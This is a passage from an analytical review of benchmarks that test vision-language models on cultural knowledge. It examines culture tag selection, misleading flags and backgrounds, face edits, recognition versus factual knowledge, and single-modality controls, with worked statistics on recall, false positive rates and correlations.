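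Language alone is not always an obstacle for strong models. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 vision-language models a picture, a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better. On the main part of the test, GPT-5 agreed with the official choice 81.3% of the time on average, and at least 80.6% of the time in each of 25 languages, including Kazakh. On open-ended questions about pictures, which are closest to captioning, it agreed only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the items were translated from English, so the results show that GPT-5's judgement is stable across languages, but not that it understands different cultures.

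One of their examples resembles the basketball caption. Two answers describe a dog tied to a bench, and one adds an inscription that is not in the image. In English, the small model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite correctly rejected the answer with the invented inscription, but in French it preferred that answer because it was more detailed.

The clearest evidence on rating cultural accuracy comes from a text-only study. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) asked models open-ended questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. An Igbo-speaking linguist and the model Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored the same 1,238 answers. They agreed very well on language quality, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near agreement) of 0.83. On cultural accuracy, kappa was below 0.12,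 barely better than chance, and Gemini's scores were too high.

Gemini may have disagreed with the linguist because it often lacked the knowledge to mark other models' answers. The linguist judged only 26.0% of Gemini's own answers fully correct. Kappa may also make the disagreement look worse than it is, since it tends to be low when nearly all scores are the same, and the linguist gave most answers a zero for accuracy. Some of the disagreement could come from the linguist's own standards, because there was only one human rater. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a comparison with two raters. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model by now, and a newer one might know more about Igbo customs.

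Human raters do not fully agree either, which limits how closely any judge can match them. *A Pilot Study on Curator-Guided Multilingual Art Description* (2026) evaluates descriptions of art for blind and partially sighted people. The correlations between its Romanian raters were only 0.32 to 0.49, depending on the quality rated. Model judges matched the human ratings best for qualities that a viewer can check directly in the picture.

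*Culture in Action* (2025) compared human and model ratings of how culturally faithful generated pictures of social activities were. When two model judges answered the same questions as the human raters, their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.10 and 0.20. The correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.47 with a scoring method that used the same models but also penalised exaggerated and invented cultural elements. This supports the suspicion that model judges are inaccurate partly because they reward cultural detail whether or not it belongs in the picture.

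Separate rating criteria for each picture may also help. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of translating the text in images, gives its judges a list of criteria for each image. Two model judges and three human annotators used these lists to score translations by four models for 440 images. Both judges ranked the models in the same order as the annotators, and their scores were always slightly higher than the human ones, by less than 2 points on average. Agreement on only four models is weak evidence, and translation has clearer right answers than cultural description. But a native speaker could write a similar list for each MaRVL pair. For the basketball pair, it could include whether the caption describes both pictures and whether anything on the players' shirts identifies the Turkish national team.

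## Culture tag selection and the cues behind a correct tag

In pairwise captioning, GPT-4V could get hints about the culture from the language of the prompt and the name of the concept. Culture tag selection removed both hints by giving it only two photographs, an English prompt and five tags to choose from: Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. GPT-4V had to reply with only a tag, so its answers don't show which cues it used.

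Cao and colleagues first had native speakers judge whether image pairs contained a cultural signal, and kept only the pairs on which all the judges agreed. They describe this step only for Chinese, with three judges, and report results only for Chinese. The filter makes the task fairer, since some pairs, such as two photographs of carrots, give no clue to where the photographer lived. It also makes the task easier, because the pairs that all three judges agree on are likely to be the most obvious.

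It is unclear how many pairs remained after filtering. The study lists 188 Chinese pairs for this task, exactly two for each of the 94 Chinese concepts, and the other languages also have two pairs per concept. A filter is unlikely to leave the same number for every concept, so 188 is probably the count before filtering.

### Five tags and no way to decline

The five tags differ in what they name. "Turkish" and "Indonesian" can each mean a language or a nationality. "Tamil" names both a language and a people, most of whom live in India and Sri Lanka. Mandarin is one of several Chinese languages, but a photograph of a Cantonese family's dinner would presumably still count as "Mandarin Chinese". If a Swahili speaker contributed a photograph of a Maasai ceremony in Kenya, the correct tag would be "Swahili", although few people who know the region would describe the ceremony that way.

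The prompt doesn't offer "none of these" or "cannot tell", so a model has to name a culture even when it detects no clue. That guess looks the same as an answer based on knowledge.

The list also makes the Chinese pictures easier, because Mandarin Chinese is the only East Asian option. A model that recognises a temple roof as East Asian, but cannot tell a Chinese temple from a Korean or Japanese one, still chooses the correct tag. If the list included Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese, the same photographs would test whether the model can tell these cultures apart.

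### What the Chinese scores mean

When the results concern a single culture, the five-way choice reduces to whether the model answered "Mandarin Chinese" or something else. A positive is an item for which "Mandarin Chinese" counts as the right answer, and a negative is an item for which it counts as wrong. Recall is the share of positives that get the tag, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that get it:

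$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of positives that the model tagged as Chinese, and $FN$ is the number that it did not. $FP$ and $TN$ are the corresponding counts for the negatives.

GPT-4V had an accuracy of 84.3%, a recall of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 20.7%. Cao and colleagues conclude that it is proficient at recognising specifically Chinese visual concepts. However, they never define the negatives, and the meaning of the false positive rate depends on which negatives they used.

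The three figures together contain a clue. If $p$ is the share of positives among all the items, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{recall} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}),$$

so $0.843 = 0.875p + 0.793(1 - p)$, which gives $p \approx 0.61$. Out of every 100 items, about 61 were positives, and GPT-4V tagged 53 of them as Chinese. The other 39 were negatives, and it tagged 8 of those as Chinese.

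The negatives may be pairs from the Chinese part of MaRVL that the judges unanimously found neutral, such as the carrots. Cao and colleagues do describe building one culturally relevant set and one neutral set. A model that picks one of five tags at random will choose "Mandarin Chinese" 20% of the time, which is very close to the 20.7% rate. If so, the false positive rate measures only which tag a model defaults to when it finds no cultural clue. The rate would be zero for a model that defaulted to "Turkish" and 100% for one that defaulted to "Mandarin Chinese", even if both were equally poor at recognizing cultural content in the pictures.

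The neutral pairs would also raise the accuracy. About 31 of its 84 points would come from Chinese photographs of carrots and similar things that GPT-4V labelled Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil or Turkish.

The rate could be close to 20% by coincidence. If the test had at most 188 items, no more than about 73 were negatives, and the rate for a larger sample could be between roughly 12% and 31%.

Alternatively, the negatives may be pictures from the other four cultures. GPT-4V would then have labelled a fifth of the Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish pictures as Chinese, which would be a serious weakness. One sentence in the study supports this reading by contrasting the task with the two earlier ones, which mixed relevant and neutral pairs. But the proportions fit badly, because Chinese pairs make up only 188 of the 858 pairs listed for the task, or 22%. With that share of positives, the same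 recall and false positive rate would give an accuracy of 81.1%. If the accuracy figure counted only exact tags, so that a Tamil pair labelled Turkish was an error, the share of positives would have to be even higher than 61%. The first reading therefore seems more likely, though only the underlying data could settle the question.

GPT-4V's recall of 87.5% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, so it picked up something in the Chinese pictures. But a model that always answered "Mandarin Chinese" would have a recall of 100%, so the false positive rate is normally used as a check. If the negatives were neutral Chinese pairs, that rate is only a partial check, because it doesn't show how often GPT-4V would mistake a Tamil or Turkish picture for a Chinese one.

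### Choosing an origin and knowing a tradition

Vision-language models are much better at choosing a tradition's origin from a list than at answering open questions about the tradition. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 728 traditions from UNESCO's records of intangible heritage, such as a Japanese technique for making silk cloth. In one task, the models saw photographs of a tradition, its title or both, and chose its country or region from a short list. Their average accuracy was 85.0% for countries and 81.2% for regions. On open questions about photographs of the same heritage, the best model, GPT-4o, answered 25.4% correctly. Part of the gap arises because the open questions sometimes required a rare term, but scores stayed low when a more lenient model judge marked the answers.

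The titles probably helped a lot. The silk technique is called *Yuki-tsumugi*, and a model can recognise the name as Japanese without knowing anything about silk. The models did worst when they saw only photographs, which were all GPT-4V saw in culture tag selection. BLEnD-Vis, the test with generated pictures of everyday things, also includes a choice between regions.

A forced choice can also produce an answer when no option is correct. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, gave four CLIP-style matching models photographs of faces and captions such as "A person from China", usually with ten countries to choose from. The photographs were labelled by race but not nationality, so no answer was right. One of the models, BLIP-2, matched 67% of the White faces with the United States and 80% of the Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo. A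 matching model always scores some caption highest, even if all ten fit about equally badly. These percentages are good evidence of which countries a model associates with a kind of face, but not of how confident it is.

BLIP-2 often chose the same country whatever else the caption contained. It matched 83% of the South Asian faces with Bhutan when the captions described an honest person and 99% when they described a lazy one. The trait hardly affected the choice of country here, so a general preference for the Bhutan captions seems a better explanation than a stereotype about national character, which is how Madasu and colleagues interpret some of their results.

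Test-makers can allow several answers instead of forcing a single choice. In *Culture in a Frame*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated comic pages that often mix cultures and asked models to choose all the cultures that fit the background. Each question had five options, of which one to five were right. If a model has to name exactly the right set, a random guess among the 31 possible sets would succeed about 3% of the time. The best of 11 open models scored 53.7%. On a sample of the questions, three graduate students scored 92% for pages with one culture, 78% for two or three and 69% for four or five. The models averaged 48.0%, 32.6% and 25.7% for the same three groups of pages.

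This format suits a photograph that could come from several places, but it needs carefully chosen labels. The comic test lists "England", "Britain" and "United Kingdom" as separate cultures, as well as "USA", "America" and "United States". If two overlapping labels appeared among the five options, a sensible answer could be marked wrong. The comic pages are also deliberately strange, with one prompt describing a German tourist in a Hawaiian grass skirt scuffling with Maori warriors, so the scores may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs.

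### Flags and landmarks

When a model picks the right tag, it may have recognised the picture's main object or used something else in the frame. If a photograph of a basketball game shows a Chinese flag over the court or Chinese characters on the scoreboard, a model can answer "Mandarin Chinese" even if it has learned nothing about how people in China play or watch basketball. A famous building, a street or the players' faces could also serve as cues. The filter doesn't remove these pairs, because a flag is a cultural signal too.

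In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) measured how much such cues matter by adding misleading ones. Their test, ConfusedTourist, begins with pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They paired each item with a second country and added that country's flag, a landmark or both. In one version, they pasted small pictures into the corners, each no more than a fifth of the original's height and width. In the other, an image generator placed the item in a new scene containing the flag or landmark. This produced 5,208 altered images, 72% of which show food, for a total of 5,451 with the originals.

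Irawan and colleagues prompted models for the item's original name and country of origin, without giving them a list of options. The prompt's wording makes the flag irrelevant. They ran 14 model settings, four of which were GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning or different answer lengths.

Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9. Using both together lowered it by no more than the sum of their separate effects. The generated scenes lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on average, compared with 8.4 for the pasted pictures. Individual models lost far more than these averages in some conditions, according to the detailed scores in the 2025 version of *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*. The table gives the share of correct countries for six of the settings. In the last column, "misled" means the share of wrong answers that named the pasted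 flag's country when the flag was a neighbouring country's.

| Model | Original picture | Distant country's flag, pasted | Neighbouring country's flag, pasted | Neighbouring country's flag, generated scene | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 24.2% | 81.6% |
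| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 24.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.5% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 63.1% |

The flag of a neighbouring country reduced accuracy much more than the flag of a distant one. This makes sense, because a neighbour's flag is harder to dismiss than, say, a Brazilian flag next to a Central Asian robe. Neighbouring countries also share many dishes and garments, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

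The pasted flags are better evidence than the generated scenes because pasting leaves the item untouched, while an image generator redraws it and may damage the details that identify it. The researchers rated a sample of 130 generated pictures 4.49 out of 5, but they rated how natural the additions looked, not whether an expert could still recognise the dish or garment. Some of the extra loss in the generated scenes could therefore come from poorer pictures, and clothing had the lowest ratings.

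Irawan and colleagues call the measure in the last column distraction likelihood:

$$D = P(\text{model names the added country} \mid \text{model names a wrong country}).$$

$D$ separates a model that follows the flag from one that simply lacks the knowledge, but it does not measure how often a model is wrong. Multiplying $D$ by the share of wrong answers gives the share of all answers that name the flag's country, which is about 38% for GPT-5 and 63% for GPT-4.1 with a neighbour's pasted flag. $D$ also does not correct for mistakes the model would have made anyway. A model that misidentifies an Uzbek dish may well call it Tajik without any flag, so $D$ probably overstates the flag's effect for neighbouring countries.

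Less accurate models also tended to be more distracted when they were wrong (a correlation of −0.76). Qwen was a partial exception, since it was more accurate than InternVL but chose the tag matching the flag more often.

Reasoning seems to partly protect GPT-5 from misleading flags, although the researchers conclude that a model's reasoning mode gave no significant protection. Pasting a neighbouring country's flag into the pictures lowered GPT-5's score by 17 points at the high reasoning setting and 28 at the minimal one. On the original pictures, the two settings scored within 4 points of each other.

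Irawan and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-30B's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input at each step. When a Brazilian flag appeared beside a plate of adobo, the model attended much more to the flag than to the food. A few parts of the prompt drove this pattern, including words about geography. The researchers then rewrote the prompt without the suspect words and told the model to judge by the object and not its surroundings. This often moved attention back to the object, but not reliably, and in one clothing example it made a partly correct answer entirely wrong.

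Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but they don't prove that this information determined the answer. Gemini's written reasoning supports the same conclusion as the weights, though. For one garment, it described the style as West or Central African, then leaned towards the Democratic Republic of Congo, citing the flag. With landmarks, it sometimes noted that the building was unrelated to the object and returned to the object.

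### Fire as a misleading symbol

A cue can also be part of the event itself. Many festivals involve a large fire at night, so fire narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the festival. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, gave nine models 77 photographs of fires and asked them to name the event. The photographs show eight festivals and a control group of ten emergencies, such as wildfires and burning buildings.

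All nine models did well on Burning Man, the arts festival in the Nevada desert, scoring 60% to 100%. None correctly named any picture of Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, and scores for Sadeh, an Iranian midwinter festival, ranged from 0% to 14.3%. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but both versions of Qwen2.5-VL labelled a wildfire as a festival.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that models take symbolic shortcuts, linking fire directly to a well-known festival, and that they favour Western events. The shortcut explanation fits the errors well, especially for the smaller Qwen model, which tended to default to Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. The Western bias explanation fits less well, because Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, scored between 0% and 10%, below the Peruvian Inti Raymi, for which GPT-4o reached 42.9%. A festival's fame on the English-speaking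 web probably explains the results better than whether it is Western.

The study is very small. The scores for Burning Man are all multiples of 20%, so there were probably only five pictures of it, and the scores for Guy Fawkes Night suggest three. Tagging one more picture correctly would raise a Burning Man score by 20 points and a Guy Fawkes Night score by about 33.

The prompt is also leading, because asking the model to identify "the cultural event or tradition" in the picture implies that there is one. A model that calls a wildfire a festival is therefore partly responding to the question. The researchers acknowledge this and call the prompt a deliberate stress test, since real users also ask leading questions. It fairly tests whether a model will contradict a user's assumption, and most of the models did so for most of the emergencies. It doesn't show how often a model would mistake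 a wildfire for a festival if simply asked what was in the picture.

GPT-4o's score of 0% on Huobajie is doubtful, because the study's example of good performance is a reply in which GPT-4o correctly names the festival and links it to the Yi people. That reply may be an illustration rather than a real answer, or the scoring may have missed correct answers, for instance by rejecting the translation "Torch Festival". A few other figures differ between the study's tables. The broad contrast between Burning Man and the less famous festivals probably holds, but the exact zeros need checking.

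### Faces and backgrounds

ConfusedTourist leaves people out of its generated scenes. In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of people's apparent ethnicity. They collected photographs of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, each showing at least one person. They then used an image generator to make the person look African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian, leaving the food or clothing unchanged. The originals and edited versions totalled about 2,500 pictures. Three models had to name the country or culture that the food, festival or clothing came from.

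Accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average for the altered pictures, but only 2.0 points lower when the new face resembled the local population, as with an East Asian face in a Korean picture. The generator edited both kinds of picture, so if editing flaws alone caused the errors, the two losses should have been similar. The control isn't perfect, since turning one East Asian face into another changes the picture less and so leaves fewer flaws, but ethnicity itself very likely accounts for much of the difference.

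The effect was concentrated in the cultures the models recognized least well. In the British and American pictures, changing the face nearly always lowered accuracy by less than 15 points. For Azerbaijan and Myanmar some losses were much larger, and the biggest gap for GPT-4o was 58 points. InternVL seemed more stable, but its accuracy in several of these categories was already below 20%, so it had little room to fall. Kim, Thu and colleagues tested only three models and five cultures, and they note that a label like "South Asian" covers many different peoples.

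Backgrounds have a similar influence. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) built the CultureMix benchmark from 247 dishes from 30 countries. They removed everything around each dish, then added a second dish, a street or landmark, or both. They generated about 23,000 pictures and asked ten models to name each dish and the country it is most closely associated with.

A second dish had a fairly small effect, but a foreign background lowered accuracy on the country by up to 14 points. Across the models, the added elements shifted about 15% of answers to the added element's country and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. The researchers also added culturally neutral objects (an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear). For Gemini, the model they report in detail, the foreign elements generally lowered accuracy at least as much as these objects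 did, which suggests that clutter alone does not explain the errors.

These pictures were generated, but a check with 100 real photographs of meals gave a similar pattern for neighbouring dishes. Models recognised a dish best next to food from the same culture, less well when it was cropped out on its own, and worst next to food from a different culture.

### When context counts as evidence

That last result also helps defend culture tag selection. The task is to choose the tag that suits the pictures, not to identify where the object in them comes from. A flag, a street sign or a row of shops is good evidence of where a photograph was taken, and a person who ignored it would answer badly. Most photographs that include a Turkish flag probably come from Turkey. ConfusedTourist deliberately breaks this connection, so its scores exaggerate how often a model would be wrong about ordinary pictures.

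A simple calculation shows how much weight a cue should get. Suppose that a picture comes from culture $A$ or culture $B$, both equally likely at first, and that the object $o$ and the surroundings $s$ are independent pieces of evidence once the culture is known. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid o, s)}{P(B \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(o \mid A)}{P(o \mid B)} \times \frac{P(s \mid A)}{P(s \mid B)}.$$

If an image shows a Filipino dish with a Brazilian flag, a model that knows the dish well might take the dish as favouring the Philippines over Brazil by 50 to 1. If the flag favours Brazil by 10 to 1, the Philippines is still ahead by 5 to 1. For a model that has never learned about the dish, the dish favours neither country, so the flag makes Brazil the better guess by 10 to 1 and following it is reasonable. This would explain why flags and faces mislead models most where their knowledge is weakest.

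However, a lack of knowledge can't fully explain these errors. GPT-4.1 named the right country for 65.0% of the original pictures in ConfusedTourist, but for only 31.3% once a neighbour's flag was in the corner, so at least a third of all its answers changed from right to wrong. Some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, but it's unlikely that all of them were. Kim, Park and colleagues found that models were more easily swayed about foods they were unsure of, but that they also changed their answers in a foreign setting for some foods they had identified consistently on a plain background. In these cases the models seem to give the surroundings too much weight.

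Whether context is a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to show. If a photo library wants to sort pictures by where people took them, it is appropriate for a model to use flags and street signs. If Cao and colleagues want to show that GPT-4V recognises Chinese visual concepts, a correct tag based on a flag doesn't support the claim. The distinction also matters for people who live away from where their traditions began. A model that relies on the street outside could label a Tamil wedding in London as British, and one that relies on faces could fail to recognise a Korean meal because the person eating it is Black.

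Telling a model to ignore the background does not reliably work. In CultureMix, an instruction to focus on the dish raised the accuracy of one small open model, Ovis2.5, from 5.7% to 6.0% on pictures with a background, while training it on mixed pictures raised it to 8.6%. Asking models to reason step by step sometimes made them rely even more on the background. A tester can learn more by changing the pictures. For culture tag selection, a tester could show each MaRVL pair once as it is and once with everything except the concept blanked out, then count how many of the correct tags the model still selects.

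## Separating recognition, factual knowledge and use of the image

Suppose a model sees a photograph of a musician with a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell, and has to say in which region people commonly play it at weddings. If the model gets this wrong, it may have mistaken the instrument for an oboe, recognised the nadaswaram without knowing where people play it, or misread the question. If it gets it right, it may have relied on a temple in the background, or guessed from the wording without using the picture. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from a single score, but they often can by asking several related questions about the same instrument.

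### One instrument, several questions

Nikandrou and colleagues wrote questions for the 1,090 concepts in CulturalBind. For the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, a model first defines the instrument from its name alone and answers questions about its appearance and background that use the name. It then names the instrument in a photograph. Finally, it answers the background question again, with the photograph and "this wind instrument" in place of the name.

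| Input | Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Define the thing | 90.5 | 82.8 | 77.4 | 56.2 |
| Name | Answer questions about its appearance | 69.3 | 56.8 | 55.7 | 39.5 |
| Name | Answer questions about its background | 67.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 32.4 |
| Photograph | Name the thing | 44.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| Photograph | Answer the same background questions | 40.2 | 33.7 | 28.1 | 23.9 |

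GPT-5.2's drop from 90.5 on definitions to 44.6 on naming exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the two tasks are marked differently. A definition passes if it clearly refers to the right thing, even with some factual errors. A name can earn full, half or no credit, and "daisy" for a photograph of chamomile earns half. Producing a rare word is also harder than explaining one.

The background questions allow a fairer comparison, since the right answer and the marking stay the same. GPT-5.2 fell from 67.7 to 40.2 when the photograph replaced the name. To check whether the photograph was distracting the models, Nikandrou and colleagues gave three of the open models the name and the photograph together. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.3 with the name alone, 39.7 with both, and 24.3 with the photograph alone. The other two also did slightly better with both than with the name alone. So the models lost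 points because they could not identify what was in the photograph.

The researchers discarded questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without a picture, which may partly explain why it had the largest drop of the 11 models. They also audited 200 questions and found that about one in ten lacked a single clear answer, so even a perfect model would probably score below 100.

If a model had to name an object before it could retrieve a fact about it, and if naming and knowing were independent, its score on the last task would be roughly

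$$P(\text{right answer}) = P(\text{names the object}) \times P(\text{knows the fact}).$$

Multiplying the two scores as if they were independent probabilities gives an estimate of about 30% for GPT-5.2 (0.446 × 0.677). Its actual score was 10 points higher, and the other models in the table beat their own estimates by 11 to 13 points. The models probably know more facts about the things they recognise. They can also answer some questions without knowing an object's exact name. For example, a model that recognises an instrument only as South Indian can still answer the question about weddings. A correct answer about a picture is therefore weak evidence that the model identified the object precisely.

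Larger models scored much higher on definitions but improved less on recognition. The definition score rose by 21 points from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to the 32-billion one, while the recognition score rose by less than 2. Between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3, the gains were 29 points for definitions and 11 for recognition. One likely reason is that the larger versions mostly have a bigger language model, with little change to the visual encoder.

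Food was the hardest subject to recognise. The models averaged 24.6 on food and drink and 46.6 on artefacts, although their text scores varied much less between subjects. Many stews look alike, and food makes up nearly 40% of the concepts, so a test with more artefacts and less food would have shown a smaller gap between image and text scores.

Nikandrou and colleagues also report that the correlation between defining a concept and recognising it was weak, between 0.16 and 0.37, and that it did not increase with model size. They conclude that the two abilities are largely separate. The second finding needs some care, because this kind of correlation depends on how many concepts a model can define. If $p$ is that share, $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average recognition scores for the concepts it can and cannot define, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all its recognition scores, then

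$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The square root is largest when $p$ is one half and shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. GPT-5.2 scored 22 points higher on concepts it could define than on those it couldn't, while the gap for the smallest InternVL3.5 model was 15 points. Yet GPT-5.2 had the lower correlation (0.18 against 0.27), largely because it could define nearly all the concepts. Had it defined only half of them, the same 22-point gap would give a correlation of about 0.3.

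The broader conclusion still holds, since GPT-5.2 scored only 41.0 on recognising the concepts it could define. That figure is a little uncertain because GPT-5.2's scores for both groups are below its overall 44.6, which is impossible if all three come from the same calculation.

A further experiment suggests that connecting an object to facts about it is a separate difficulty from recognising it. Nikandrou and colleagues used knowledge editing, a way of making a small, targeted change to a trained model, to teach models the names of things they had failed to recognise. After one such edit, Gemma 3 12B correctly named the things in all the photographs it had been taught and in 62.4% of other photographs of the same concepts, but it answered only 17.4% of the background questions about the taught photographs. In a sample of 435 of the model's answers to such questions across the editing methods,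 the edits corrected 40, made 25 wrong and left 370 as they were.

Some of these failures must come from missing facts, because the model often could not answer the background questions even when given the name. But the researchers cite evidence that a model may identify what a picture shows only in its later layers, after the layers that retrieve facts. If that is right, a model could name the nadaswaram in a photograph, and answer correctly where people play it when given the name, but still fail the combined question.

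### When a picture makes the question easier

In BLEnD-Vis, most models did better with a picture than without one. Tan and colleagues asked, for example, in which of four regions jelly is a common snack for preschool children. The options were Greece, North Korea, Assam and West Java, and the answer was West Java. The image version shows the jelly and calls it "this snack". On average, 12 models chose the right region in 52.0% of the text questions and 69.8% of the image questions. GPT-4o scored 63.4% and 92.0%, and got both versions right for 60.8% of the questions. These three figures determine how often each combination of answers occurred:

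| GPT-4o | Image version right | Image version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text version right | 60.8% | 2.5% |
| Text version wrong | 31.2% | 5.5% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the 60.8% as a sign that models integrate text and images poorly. However, GPT-4o got only 63.4% of the text versions right, so it could not have got both versions right more often than that. When it answered the text version correctly, it also answered the image version correctly 96% of the time. More surprisingly, it got the image version right for 85% of the questions it got wrong in text. The pictures must have contained information that the text questions lacked.

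This result is the opposite of CulturalBind's partly because CulturalBind requires the object's name, while BLEnD-Vis requires only a choice between four regions. A model that cannot name a snack may still choose the right region because the kitchen around it looks Indonesian. The image generator's prompt also named the region, so the generator may have added local scenery, faces or clothes to images of otherwise ordinary objects.

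In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball. It chose North Korea in the text version and correctly chose Greece when it saw the picture. A chess set looks much the same in both countries, so the model either used something else in the picture or guessed correctly by chance. Real photographs gave similar scores in a small check with three models, but this does not rule out regional cues, because web photographs of chess in Greece also tend to show Greek surroundings.

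The text questions were also unusually hard, because a word like "chess" or "jelly" gives little information about a region. Models seem to have defaulted to well-known countries. When given the region and asked to identify the item, they averaged 64.9% for the United States and 49.5% for North Korea. When given the item and asked to identify the region, their average rose to 77.4% for the United States and fell to 35.5% for North Korea.

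A test that also asks models to choose from four regions, but uses real photographs of particular places, gave the opposite result. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) collected one photograph each of 499 heritage sites in the Philippines. It asked seven models whether each site was in Metro Manila, Luzon, the Visayas or Mindanao, once with the site's name and once with its photograph. Every model did worse with the photograph. Gemini-3.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 83.6%, and GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost 24 percentage points.

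The answer format alone does not explain the BLEnD-Vis result. How much the name and the picture each reveal about the answer seems to matter more. The name of a church can identify one building, and sometimes includes its town, while churches on different islands can look very similar. The word "chess" does not identify Greece, but a picture of chess players in a Greek square might. A gap between text and image scores is good evidence about a model's visual abilities only if an expert could answer equally well from either.

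CulturalBind comes closer to this than BLEnD-Vis. Its filter was meant to keep only photographs that a knowledgeable person could identify by sight, though a language model made the first selection and there are no human scores to confirm it.

Scores also depend on the wrong options. De Leon and colleagues asked seven models to match sites with their names or photographs. When the wrong options were different kinds of site, such as a bridge and a fort for a church, all seven scored at least 90%, but this version mostly tests whether a model can distinguish kinds of site. When the wrong options were the same kind of site, scores ranged from 58.5% to 92.9%.

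Some errors have nothing to do with pictures or culture. Tan and colleagues trained four models on text questions from BLEnD-Vis and then tested them on separate image questions. PaliGemma2-10B's score rose from 52.7% to 92.6%, although the training included no pictures and none of the facts in the test. The model had probably learned how to answer this type of question, and could already extract much of what it needed from the pictures. Its original score is therefore a poor measure of its cultural knowledge. The other three models gained between 4 and 15 points.

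### Removing the image or the question

A single-modality control repeats a test with part of the input missing, to find out how much the rest gives away. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, applied two such controls to PoVisLE, a test of Polish culture and language with 1,117 images and 2,366 questions. The most accurate of their 16 models was a version of Qwen3.5-397B that reasons before it answers. It had the following scores:

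| Type of question | Complete input | Without the image | Without the question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% | 0.4% |
| Yes/no | 83.9% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 50% |
| Open-ended | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0% | 0% |

Kołos and colleagues repeat each multiple-choice question with the options in rotated positions, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, the chance level is therefore only $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%. This rule also penalises a model that always chooses the first option.

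Qwen usually needed the image, but it could answer more than a quarter of the multiple-choice questions from the text alone. The results without the question are more worrying, because Qwen lost only 10 points on multiple choice when it saw just the picture and the options. If a photograph shows a bowl of soup and the four options are the names of soups, the model can pick the soup in the picture whatever the question is. It still has to recognise the soup, but a correct answer does not show that it understood the Polish question.

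Kołos and colleagues had already checked for this problem while building the test. They reviewed multiple-choice items that models solved more than about 60% of the time without the question, and rewrote or removed items that models could answer without the image. Tests built without such checks probably contain more items that models can answer without the question or the image.

A low score in a no-image control can also be misleading. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well on the complete multiple-choice questions (62.5% and 61.3%), but when given the same text without the image, GPT-5.4 scored 24.0% and Claude only 4.4%. Claude may have declined to answer more often, in which case its score would understate how much the text alone helps. Telling the models to guess and counting refusals separately from wrong answers would help.

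Changing the language of the question is another control. Kołos and colleagues translated 465 questions into English and German and corrected the translations by hand. The small Qwen3.5-9B gained 8.3 points in English, so some of its errors in Polish came from the language rather than a lack of knowledge about Poland. The large Qwen lost about 7 points in both English and German. Similarly, in translate-test results on MaRVL, English helped weaker models and hurt GPT-4V. The open-ended answers still had to be in Polish, which may have made the translated questions more confusing.

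Under PoVisLE's marking rules, the answer *Powstanie Warszawskie* (the Warsaw Uprising) is wrong because standard Polish spells the name without capitals. A model that gives this answer has recognised the event and produced its name, but it gets the same score as a model that recognised nothing. This is reasonable for a test of Polish, but it makes the open-ended scores harder to interpret as a measure of cultural knowledge.

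### The same question in text, pictures and speech

*MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds speech to the comparison. The test covers eight Asian countries and ten languages. For each country, local teams wrote 500 questions about pictures and reworded each one so it made sense without the picture. They then used speech synthesis to make a spoken version of the reworded question. The answer options are the same in all three versions and appear as text. Every question is available in English and at least one local language.

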